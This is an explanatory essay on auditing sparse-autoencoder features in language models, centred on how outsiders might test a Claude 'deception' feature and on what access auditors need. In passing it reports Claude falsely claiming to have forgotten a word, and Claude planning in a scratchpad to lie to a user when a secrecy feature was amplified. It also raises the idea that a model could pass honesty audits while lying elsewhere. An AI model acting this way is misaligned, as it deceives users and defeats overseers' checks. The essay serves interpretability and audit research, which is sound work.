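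The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they began with a date and reported an event, and in novels, they described people taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who had looked at only one collection would have confidently given the neuron a name that was probably wrong.

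To see how common this was, two annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether each set was a neuron's top ten or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-ten sets and 14% of the random ones. Across four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also ranked sentences along random directions in BERT's activation space. The top ten sentences shared a pattern 82% of the time, about as often as they did for neurons. So in BERT, a convincing list of examples was no evidence that a direction had any special role.

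Part of the cause is that similar sentences lie close together in the activation space, and each collection occupies its own region of that space. The sentences furthest along a direction in one collection therefore tend to resemble each other, but they differ from the sentences furthest along the same direction in another collection. Similarly, people in the far north-east of France have a good deal in common, as do people in the far north-east of Spain, but the meaning of "north-east" can't be worked out from what either group has in common.

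Anthropic's pages are less exposed to this problem because they draw on Common Crawl and The Pile, which are far more varied than a set of Quora questions. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) defends its neuron examples in the same way, noting that each set came from at least two parts of The Pile. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations came from only one kind of text.

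Templeton and colleagues also have a result that counts against the illusion. They looked up the texts that most activated the simpler directions from their steering comparison and couldn't interpret any of those directions, so their method does not produce a convincing list for every direction. But they did this for only a few case studies, and their texts include no conversations with Claude, where a feature could show a different pattern.

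A label can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature from earlier OpenAI research that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Every example on its feature page would contain "stop", so a reader might well label the feature "stop". Suppose that 1,000 texts contain the word and the feature is active on 50 of them. The label fits those 50, but it also describes the other 950, on which the feature is inactive. The feature page leaves those texts out, so a reader would not see from the page that the label is too broad.

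To measure such errors, the OpenAI researchers used a program that writes a simple explanation for each feature. It starts from texts that activate the feature and cuts each one down to the shortest ending that still does so. It then tests which of the remaining tokens it can replace without turning the feature off. The result is a set of short token patterns with gaps, which the researchers scored in two ways:

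$$\text{precision}=P(\text{feature active}\mid\text{pattern present})$$

$$\text{recall}=P(\text{pattern present}\mid\text{feature active})$$

One explanation had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. The feature was active almost every time the pattern it described appeared, but that pattern was present in only 56% of the feature's activations. The sample texts contain "pranks", "Puns", "Prankster" and the username "mepwn12", so the feature may respond to pieces of words more than to any idea.

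These scores measure how well the pattern predicts the feature's activations, though they are easy to misread as scores for the feature. A recall of 0.56 means that the pattern matches 56% of the feature's sampled activations, not that the feature misses 44% of the cases it should catch. If the pattern is the concept, then precision measures the feature's sensitivity to it and recall measures the feature's specificity. This feature is therefore highly sensitive to the pattern but not very specific to it. The recall figure is rough because it comes from a sample of at most 16 activations.

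A reader of a feature page can estimate a proposed label's recall by checking how many of the examples fit it, as long as the page shows a fair sample. The reader can't estimate precision, because that requires texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature.

### Testing a deception feature

Suppose an outsider wants to test the claim that one of Claude's features detects deception. Anthropic's appendix lists several candidates, including 34M/25989927, described as "Descriptions of people fooling, tricking, or deceiving others".

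The claim could mean that the feature is active on text about deception, or that it is active when Claude itself deceives someone. A safety team would mostly care about Claude's own deception. Templeton and colleagues warn against confusing the two, and point out that knowing about lies, being able to lie, and actually lying are three different things.

An outside researcher can largely settle whether the feature's strong activations occur on text about deception by reading the page's top texts and the samples from weaker bands, and checking how many involve somebody being fooled. To judge the feature's specificity overall, the researcher would also need each band's share of the activations, which Anthropic could print on the page without revealing any weights.

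The page can't show how often the feature misses deception. To find out, an outsider would collect new texts about deception, such as a forged signature, a bluff at poker and a surprise party, and measure the feature's strength on each. This would require at least a readout service, where users send text and get back the strengths of a few chosen features. The company would keep both the dictionary and the activations private.

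Such a service wouldn't have to reveal the width of Claude's residual stream either. A table of strengths for 90 features has a rank of at most 90, however many texts the user sends, and Claude's width is almost certainly in the thousands. Anthropic's researchers already had something similar for their own use. The paper's credits list a basic server for running the dictionary and interfaces that show which features are active on a prompt.

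Testing whether the feature is active when Claude lies would require the same readout on Claude's own replies, as well as cases in which Claude is known to be lying. In one possible case from the paper, the researchers asked Claude to "forget" something, and Claude claimed to have done it, although the design of a transformer makes this kind of forgetting impossible.

The researchers noticed that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before Claude's reply. When they clamped this feature to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the "forgotten" word and explained that it could not actually forget. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. The researchers had not expected the conflict feature to be involved, which suggests that monitoring only the features with "deceiving" in their descriptions could miss other relevant ones.

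A false reply may not be deceptive, though. Claude may have been mistaken about its own abilities or treated the request as a game. In a better test, experimenters would give Claude a fact and compare conversations in which they tell it to hide the fact from the user with conversations in which it shares the fact openly. They would also include conversations in which Claude honestly explains how a fraud works, to check that the feature isn't just responding to the topic.

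Hosted steering could test whether the feature helps to cause the lie. If it does, setting the feature to zero in the conversations about hidden facts should make Claude lie less often. Turning the feature up far beyond its natural range would be weaker evidence. When the researchers clamped a secrecy feature to five times its maximum, Claude used a scratchpad, where it could write out its reasoning, to plan to lie to the user.

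The hardest use to evaluate is an alarm that monitors real conversations for lies, because its value depends on how often Claude lies in them. If one reply in 1,000 were a lie, and the alarm detected 90% of lies and went off on 1% of honest replies, then in a million replies it would detect 900 lies and raise 9,990 false alarms. Only about 8% of its alarms would be correct. Outsiders can't measure the false alarm rate without access to real conversations. Anthropic could measure it and publish the result without publishing the conversations, but outsiders would have to trust the figure.

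### Re-analyses and critiques

Some outsiders checked Anthropic's claims using only the paper and the pages. A commenter on *EIS XIII*, Stephen Casper's critique of the Claude study, examined a feature for advanced AI causing unintended harm. The commenter found that some texts in the weakest band were closely related to that subject, including dialogue about machines programmed to destroy all technology except their own. Ideally, texts in that band would be only loosely related.

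The commenter worried that the feature's sensitivity was poor, and that an alarm based on it would need a threshold near zero to avoid missing such texts. That would be a serious problem if most of the feature's weak activations were unrelated to its name, as they were for the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

This is a single example, and the commenter admitted picking it by hand. A feature's strength also varies from token to token, so it may be weak on one word and stronger a few words later. Measuring the feature on a few hundred texts about dangerous AI would show how common the problem is, but outsiders would need the readout service to do that.

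*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* disputes Anthropic's conclusion that features rarely match neurons, arguing that the correlation of 0.3 Anthropic treated as weak is very high. In a simulation with random numbers, the best correlation between a feature and any neuron was below 0.02.

The simulation shows that features and neurons are related, which is unsurprising because they respond to the same text in the same model. Anthropic wanted to know whether a feature was simply a copy of one neuron. At a correlation of 0.3, the neuron accounts for only 9% of the variation in the feature's strength, so Anthropic's conclusion holds for the 82% of features whose best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. A commenter on the notes found it natural that the other 18% had closer matches, since some neurons have a single clear meaning and a good dictionary ought to find them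 too.

Casper's own complaint was mainly that the paper lacked comparisons. He scored it against ten predictions he had made before it came out. If he had given a result probability $p$, he added $1-p$ points if the paper achieved it and subtracted $p$ points if it didn't. The total was −0.74, and he concluded that the paper had "underperformed my expectations".

The score implies a fairly small disappointment. He credited the paper with three of the ten results, and the score was three minus the sum of his probabilities, so he had expected 3.74 results.

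In the replies to *EIS XIII*, Casper described a test that would have impressed him more. Researchers would first choose a list of changes to a model's behaviour, then make those changes with features and compare the results with those of finetuning and other methods. He admitted that a fair comparison would be difficult, because training a dictionary takes so much computing power before the first change.

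One commenter replied that independent researchers could do some of the missing experiments themselves, but could not test whether the method works on a model of Claude's size, as Anthropic had. This is a good reason for Anthropic to have started with that test, but it does not fully answer Casper. Outsiders could make his comparisons only on models for which they had a dictionary, so Anthropic had to make them on Claude. Anthropic's October 2024 study of social bias did compare steering with prompting, but it reached no firm conclusion about which was better.

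Casper also criticised Anthropic's paper for not discussing earlier work on interpretability illusions, and named the BERT study. I think the criticism is fair. The samples from weaker bands and the comparison with neurons partly protect against the illusion, but comparing a feature's top texts across several separate collections would have made the paper more convincing. Gao and colleagues do cite the BERT study as a reason for measuring precision as well as recall.

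In the prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, Manifold users bet on whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of Casper's ten results by 26 May 2025, on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The market resolved to "no". This is weak evidence of slow progress, since the market would also have resolved to "no" if researchers had achieved seven.

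### The turn to open-weight models

Outsiders who wanted to do these experiments needed an open-weight model, and by early 2025 several such models had full dictionaries. On such a model, a researcher can do every task in the table and can also train a new dictionary on any text. A commenter on the *Comments* notes had helped to train one on a version of the open-weight model Pythia that was finetuned for chess. The training text was all chess data, and the features were all about chess. A researcher studying deception could train a dictionary on text with many examples of lying, which might produce more detailed features for deception.

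The study most relevant to the deception example is by Vetter and colleagues (2026), which linked emergent misalignment in open-weight models to features including those for deception and manipulation. Anyone with suitable hardware can repeat these experiments, check whether the same features activate on new text, and set them to zero.

The study makes it more plausible that the deception features on Anthropic's list play the same part in Claude, and Anthropic's researchers can use it to decide what to test. But the directions, steering strengths and misbehaviour rates don't transfer to Claude. A threshold that separates lies from honest replies in Llama could be useless for a Claude feature with the same label.

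Model size is another obstacle. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries for a series of models with the same design as GPT-4, keeping the number of active features fixed. Larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. A concept that has a clear feature in a small model's dictionary may therefore be less distinct or missing in a dictionary of similar size for a large model.

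Results do not always carry over between open-weight models either. When Duan tried to predict the side effects of steering in four of them, the most useful predictor varied by model. A finding that held in a dozen models of different sizes and from different companies would be a much better guide to Claude than a finding from one, but someone with access to Claude's internals would still have to confirm it.

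### The case for deeper access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that outside auditors should get such access. They distinguish several levels:

- Black-box access lets auditors send inputs to a system and study the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as some activations or the probabilities of possible next words.
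- White-box access covers everything inside the model, including weights, activations and gradients, and lets auditors finetune it.
- De facto white-box access lets auditors run any process they like on the model, but not copy its weights.

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" also describes "outside-the-box" access, which means access to information about the system, such as its training data, documentation and the company's own test results. Feature pages fit best in this category, since they are findings the company chose to share. Hosted steering is grey-box access. The paper classifies mechanistic interpretability as requiring at least de facto white-box access.

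Black-box tests fall short for several reasons. A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Auditors also can't study the parts of a system separately, so they may not be able to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying problem.

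The last point matters most for deception. A model could learn to answer an auditor's honesty questions truthfully and still lie elsewhere, and someone who sees only the text can't tell a good lie from an honest answer. Internal evidence could help distinguish them if researchers had a working detector.

Casper doubted in his other critique that dictionaries had been shown to be that useful. That doubt is compatible with his argument for white-box access, which doesn't depend on dictionaries. Auditors can use gradients to search efficiently for inputs that make a model misbehave, and they can finetune the model to look for dangerous abilities it doesn't normally display. These methods may be a stronger reason for deeper access than any dictionary feature.

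*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on the advantages of black-box access, which it treats as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests show how a system would behave in practice, work on any system regardless of its internals, and avoid some of the risks of stronger access. The paper leaves open when auditors need more access. Testing for deception may well require it, since outputs alone may not show whether a system is deceptive. Testing whether a hiring system treats men and women differently may often not, because an auditor can change the name on an application and compare the results.

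To guard against leaks, Casper and colleagues propose that auditors could run their programs through an interface on the company's machines, work at a secure site, or accept legal obligations like those of auditors in other industries. The readout service for the deception test would be a small step toward full de facto white-box access, which would also let the outsider fit probes, remove features and train a new dictionary without taking the weights away.

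Anthropic advertises less access to Claude's internals for outside researchers than testers had in the 2024 steering trial. The company says it has made Claude available to selected researchers working on safety and social impacts since 2022, before Claude was a commercial product. On a support page, it asks alignment researchers for their institution and role, a two- or three-sentence research plan, and links to relevant work. The page offers them the API and doesn't mention activations, features or weights.

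A company could privately agree to give auditors more access, and readers of the audit would not know unless the auditors told them. Casper and colleagues therefore want every audit to state what access the auditors had and which methods they used. The same rule would suit claims about features. If an outside team is reported to have confirmed a deception feature, readers need to know whether the team ran new conversations through the model or only read the examples on the feature's page.
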